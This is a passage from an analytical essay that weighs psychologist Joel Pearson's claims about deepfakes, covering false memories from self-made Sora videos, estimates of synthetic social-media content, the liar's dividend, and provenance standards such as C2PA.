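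Existing theory gives his idea only partial support. Psychologists who explain continued influence by a gap in a mental model are referring to a person's understanding of an event, such as who was driving the car, while Pearson is referring to what a person knows about Swift. A fake sexual image of her leaves no event unexplained once people learn it is fake, so the gap explanation gives little reason to expect its influence to persist. Spearing and colleagues also note that corrections often remove false impressions of a person's character. They suggest that warnings might work better when a deepfake contradicts what a well-known person has said or done before. This is close to Pearson's point, but they leave it for others to test.

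A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show the same deepfake to people who know a lot about the person in it and people who know almost nothing, tell both groups it was fake, and ask a week later what they think of that person. None of these experiments did that, so Pearson's claim remains a reasonable guess.

### Mistaking a video for a memory

Psychologists use "long-term memory" for anything people retain for more than about a minute, which includes any deepfake they can describe the next day. The more interesting claim is that people later mistake what the video showed for something that happened.

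Pearson's best example is his own experience with Sora 2. In *Joel Pearson on putting human first, 5 rules for intuition*, he described spending several hours making videos of himself interviewing famous people, collecting Academy Awards, playing in an orchestra and climbing El Capitan, none of which he had ever done. After watching the clips repeatedly, he had moments of thinking, "wait, did I do the thing?" His source monitoring slipped in those moments, then recovered when he reminded himself that he had never interviewed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

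Requarth tells a similar story about his friend Andrew Deutsch, who has worked in animation and augmented reality for 20 years. Deutsch used Sora to make a video of himself climbing Mount Rushmore and watched it several times. A few weeks later, while getting his dog ready for a walk, he briefly seemed to remember the climb. "It felt like a memory, very faintly," he said.

Requarth explains that someone could make a fake and later be taken in by it because two memories fade at different speeds. At first Deutsch remembers both typing the request and the picture of himself on the mountain, so he knows where the picture came from. But he made the clip once and watched it several times. Each viewing strengthens his memory of the picture, while his memory of making it fades. Eventually he may remember the scene vividly but not its source. In The World's *AI may be messing with our memories*, Requarth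 says that ordinary photographs can have the same effect. Loftus told him that her house burned down when she was in high school, and a magazine printed photographs of the fire. She has looked at them so often that she now remembers little else about it.

An older experiment makes the Sora stories more believable. Murphy and colleagues describe research in which people who watched a doctored video of themselves cheating at a task were more likely to believe they had cheated. Those people did not know the video was fake, whereas Pearson and Deutsch had made theirs.

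Plausibility also matters. Loftus told Requarth that people who had never been to Russia would easily reject a picture of themselves in a Siberian prison, even if it gave them a strange feeling. The clips that most unsettled another Sora user, Elena Piech, showed her in her own apartment, which the software had reconstructed well enough to feel "65 percent there". By this reasoning, Pearson should worry more about a fake of himself giving an ordinary lecture than about fake clips of him winning Academy Awards, because he has given many real lectures.

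This evidence falls well short of showing that deepfakes commonly leave lasting false memories. The Sora stories come from a few heavy users of the app, and both men rejected the false memory. Most of the studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed measured effects straight after the video. Hedrih reports that when some participants in the Irish study returned a week later, at least 86 per cent correctly identified the fake story from the first round. Researchers can no longer study people using the Sora app because OpenAI closed it about six months after launch, reportedly to move resources to coding tools. Other programs can make similar clips.

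Pearson's idea of using such videos as therapy relies on the same effect, since repeatedly watching yourself succeed makes success feel "very visceral and real". In December 2025 he knew of no trials. Dawson replied that people were already using the technology for phobias, but did not name a trial either. The general idea is older than Sora 2, since Clark and Lewandowsky cite a 2021 editorial called *Can deepfakes improve therapy?* Piech says that after watching a video of herself dancing fluently to K-pop, she began to feel that she might be able to do it.

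The therapy does not have to depend on false memories. Athletes have long pictured themselves performing well without believing that they have already won, and a nervous speaker could use a video the same way. A useful trial would compare the videos with this kind of imagined practice, which is free. It should also test what patients remember months later, because some false memories could be dangerous. Someone who vaguely remembers climbing El Capitan, but never did, might attempt it, though a speaker's false memory of a successful speech is probably harmless.

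## What happens to trust when a recording no longer proves anything

Pearson's claims about detection and memory concern people who have watched a fake. His claim about trust also covers people who haven't, because anyone who knows that convincing fakes exist may start to doubt genuine recordings. In the June 2026 talk at UNSW Centre for Ideas, he said that "political trust, all kinds of trust is really taking a hit". He blamed deepfakes, added that conspiracy theories are on the rise, and expected trust in what people see online to get "a bit more difficult before it gets better". He cited no survey or experiment for these claims.

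These remarks conflate three kinds of trust. A person can doubt a particular recording, such as a clip of a minister taking cash, or its source, such as the newspaper that posted it. They can also lose trust in people and institutions generally. One kind of trust can fall without the others falling. For example, someone who learns how good deepfakes are may stop believing anonymous clips and rely more on a newspaper.

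Less trust in recordings is not always a loss. What matters is discernment, the ability to tell real recordings from fake ones. A person who calls every video fake lacks it because they reject every real video along with every deepfake.

### How much of social media is synthetic

Pearson estimates that over half, perhaps 60 to 70 per cent, of what people see on social media is synthetic. Hany Farid, a leading specialist in digital manipulation, similarly thinks that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. Actual counts are mostly lower, and they measure different things.

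The video-editing company Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classified the first 500 videos by hand for *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports what GPTZero, which sells AI detectors, found in the feeds of people who use its browser extension. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on images people posted about the election. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the research group AI Forensics of top search results for ordinary hashtags.

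| Source | What it counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Kapwing | First 500 videos on one new TikTok account, May 2026 | 59% |
| Kapwing | First 500 YouTube Shorts on one new account | 21% |
| AI Forensics, cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues | Top search results on TikTok and Instagram, June 2025 | About 25% |
| Cui | Posts in users' feeds on five platforms, July to October 2026 | 18% |
| Livernoche and colleagues | Election images on X, Bluesky and Reddit, April 2025 | 5.9% |

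Only the TikTok figure supports Pearson, and it comes from a single account on which TikTok had no data. Kapwing also counted low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voiceovers, some of which may use real footage. The share varies widely by subject. In Kapwing's larger sample of 10,742 TikTok videos, AI slop made up 57 per cent of those under children's tags and 1.3 per cent of those about fashion. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) gives a range of 18 to 40 per cent for TikTok results about history and 3 to 17 per cent for health.

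Cui's 18 per cent is an average of rates that range from 42 per cent on LinkedIn to about 5 per cent on Reddit and YouTube, and the tool seems to judge mainly writing. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar estimate of over 40 per cent for long LinkedIn posts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages contains AI text. These figures mainly concern text, though, and have no bearing on whether people can believe what they see.

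The number of clips people make is also a poor guide. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, estimate that specialised services generate 6.2 to 9.5 billion AI videos a year, including private clips. Even public fakes may reach few people. In the Canadian data, AI images made up 7.9 per cent of the election images on X but drew 0.5 per cent of the views.

So 60 to 70 per cent is too high for social media as a whole. "Over half" probably is too, though either figure could be right for some people's TikTok feeds. Most synthetic posts also aren't deepfakes, and a Cookie Monster cartoon doesn't weaken trust in video evidence. Even among posts that spread misinformation, most don't use AI. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports AI images or video in 24 per cent of such posts on TikTok, 7 per cent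 on Facebook and 2.6 per cent on Instagram.

### Why the share matters

How often a viewer is right to suspect a clip depends on the share of clips that are fake. Suppose she watches 1,000 clips and correctly judges 60 per cent of the fake ones and 60 per cent of the real ones, a little better than people did in several of the face experiments.

| | 5% of clips are fake | 50% of clips are fake |
|---|---|---|
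| Fake clips she calls fake | 30 | 300 |
| Real clips she calls fake | 380 | 200 |
| Chance that a clip she calls fake is fake | 7% | 60% |
| Chance that a clip she calls real is real | 97% | 60% |
| Her mistakes | 400 | 400 |
| Mistakes if she believed everything | 50 | 500 |

Her skill is the same in both columns. But when fakes are rare, nearly all the clips she rejects are genuine, and she would make far fewer mistakes by believing everything. Some mistakes do more harm than others, though. Accepting a fake plea for money is worse than doubting a real video of a cat.

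In *Too good to be true* (Diaz, 2026), the cyber security researcher Dali Kaafar advises people to treat what they see online as suspect until they have grounds to believe it. This is sensible when half the clips are fake, or when a clip includes a request for money, but if one in twenty is fake, anyone who followed the advice strictly would reject a lot of true information.

### Doubt about genuine footage

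Warnings make people doubt genuine material. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, a genuine video convinced fewer viewers when a warning wrongly called it a deepfake. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them even when they were true or written by a human. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research suggesting that labels can also make people more inclined to believe misleading AI content that has no label.

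The people in these experiments had reason to doubt the item in front of them because they had been told it was fake or came from AI. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) tested the effect of a deepfake without a warning. They showed 2,005 people in the UK either a short excerpt from a deepfake of Barack Obama or the full video, which reveals the trick. The excerpts fooled few people but left more of them unsure whether the video was true, and those who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media. This gives Pearson some support, although it concerns only trust in news on social media.

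### Calling a real recording fake

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the phrase, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses it as the probability, from a voter's point of view, that a recording is fake after it has passed whatever check she applies. A clip that the viewer above judges real has a 3 per cent chance of being fake if fakes are rare, but a 40 per cent chance if they make up half of what she sees. A politician caught on genuine video could therefore deny it much more credibly when fakes are common.

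The liar's dividend grows when voters believe fakes are common, so exaggerated estimates help liars. If Pearson's estimate of 60 to 70 per cent is too high, repeating it to audiences may help liars a little.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned about real political scandals and then saw a hypothetical response from the politician. When people had read about the scandal, a false denial raised support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence. It did little when they had watched a video. However, the experiments predate Sora 2, and false denials may work better against video once people know how easily anyone can fake it.

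Politicians already use AI as an excuse to disown recordings. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol blamed AI for a recording, arguing that his opponents could easily find samples of his voice. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compares public replies to his post with replies to a post containing an actual deepfake. The replies to Ardol showed less trust and more uncertainty, and one person told him he was not important enough to fake. The comparison doesn't separate distrust of the recording from distrust of his denial, so it can't show whether the denial helped him.

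A false denial can also help the person who makes it without convincing anyone, a benefit that surveys of voters don't measure. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander who is confronted with a video of himself giving an unlawful order and claims that someone cloned his voice. He may delay the trial and force expensive disputes between experts even if the judges never believe him.

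The evidence supports a narrower effect than the one Pearson describes. People grow less sure of particular recordings, and some politicians can exploit that doubt, but the evidence does not show a general loss of trust. Schiff and colleagues found that false denials did not lower trust in the media. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that 40 per cent of people trust most news most of the time, the same share as in 2023 and 2024, even though convincing image generators spread widely in those years. Trust may have fallen since, but deepfakes would be only one of many possible causes.

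### Trusted institutions and meeting in person

Pearson offers two remedies. He thinks people will have to trust content only when they know its source checks facts. He also values direct contact, such as his own with the audience in the room, because it does not pass through digital media.

Pearson asks people to rely on institutions, but many people distrust them, and he says himself that political trust is falling. Still, people can manage without trusting institutions in general if they have a few sources with good records on particular subjects, such as a weather bureau for floods or a local paper for council meetings. Unlike an anonymous account, an outlet whose reputation suffers when it publishes a fake also has a reason to check first. This doesn't help people who trust nobody, or who trust an outlet that misleads them, and Pearson has no answer for them.

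Checking is also slow. In a profile reposted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2026), Farid is confident that he can solve almost any case, but says, "Within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over." Pearson's remedy works better than debunking here because a viewer who waits for a trusted outlet to publish a clip doesn't need anyone to refute all the others.

Meeting in person prevents the live impersonation now possible on video calls, but nobody can meet every witness to a distant war. It also proves only who is speaking, since people can still lie face to face. Pearson, though, offered it as a contrast with digital media, not as a way to follow the news. Meeting in person suits families and business partners, who can use the occasion to agree on a code word or a number to call back.

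### Records of where a recording came from

Provenance, a checkable record of where a piece of media came from and how it changed, may help when people can't rely on the source's reputation. A camera or an AI program can attach a signed record to a file, using a standard called C2PA. Some AI companies also hide a watermark in the picture, as Google does with SynthID. Footage of a bombing could then carry evidence of its origin even if nobody has heard of the person who filmed it.

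Platforms have handled these records badly so far. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 pictures and videos from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signals, but the platforms labelled only 36 of 59 uploads. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 and X only 7 of 17. When the researchers downloaded the posts, most of the signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools can read. The platforms had also labelled only 33 per cent of the deepfakes that the team found by searching for terms such as "war" and "flood".

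Companies often fail to read each other's records. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* describes a March 2026 test in which Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI, which has the same owner, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed them. Coverage should improve, because EU law has required AI companies to put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate since August 2026. The law allows four extra months for systems already on the market.

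Signing genuine recordings makes unsigned ones more suspect, which is a problem for people who can't sign theirs. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 clips are fake, and that 80 per cent of the 950 real ones carry a signature nobody can forge. That leaves 190 real clips and 50 fakes unsigned, so the chance that an unsigned clip is fake rises from 5 to 21 per cent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this as a penalty for not signing. A political party can easily avoid it, but a witness with an old phone can't. Phone makers could reduce the problem by signing recordings automatically without naming the owner, though a witness hiding from a violent government might not want to rely on that.

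Provenance works best alongside Pearson's first remedy. A signature can show that a file came from a particular newsroom but not that the scene was unstaged, so viewers still have to decide whether to trust the newsroom. Trusting a source is also little use to viewers who can't tell its videos from imitations. Diaz reports that Stephen Collins, a media researcher at Macquarie University, fell for a deepfake of physicist Brian Cox announcing evidence of extraterrestrial life.

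### Uncertainty as a threat

Not knowing what to believe is a kind of uncertainty, and Pearson thinks the brain responds to uncertainty as a threat. At the UNSW Centre for Ideas, he said that being unable to predict the future triggers fear circuits in the limbic system and the amygdala, as a venomous snake would. All animals react this way, he said, so people shouldn't see their anxiety about AI as a personal failing.

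Pearson advises people to accept uncertainty and build habits for handling it. One is reframing, in which people expose themselves to a little uncertainty each day and practise seeing it as exciting until this becomes automatic. Another is box breathing, which means counting about four seconds for each breath in, hold and breath out. He also recommends an app that periodically asks users to name exactly how they feel, because people can't calm themselves if they haven't noticed they are anxious.

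Pearson's own examples suggest that the snake comparison is too strong. He pointed out that people pay for roller coasters, frightening films and meals where they don't know what the chef will serve. Uncertainty seems to frighten people mainly when they could lose something that matters to them, such as a job.

He offers this advice for AI change generally, including worries about work, mortgages and children's education, and does not apply it to deepfakes. It only partly suits them, because those worries concern the future, while someone looking at a suspicious clip wants to know whether something has already happened. Breathing slowly can't answer that. Noticing an emotion may still be useful, since someone who realises that a clip has made them furious can at least wait before sharing it. Kaafar likewise tells people to step back when content provokes overwhelming emotion.
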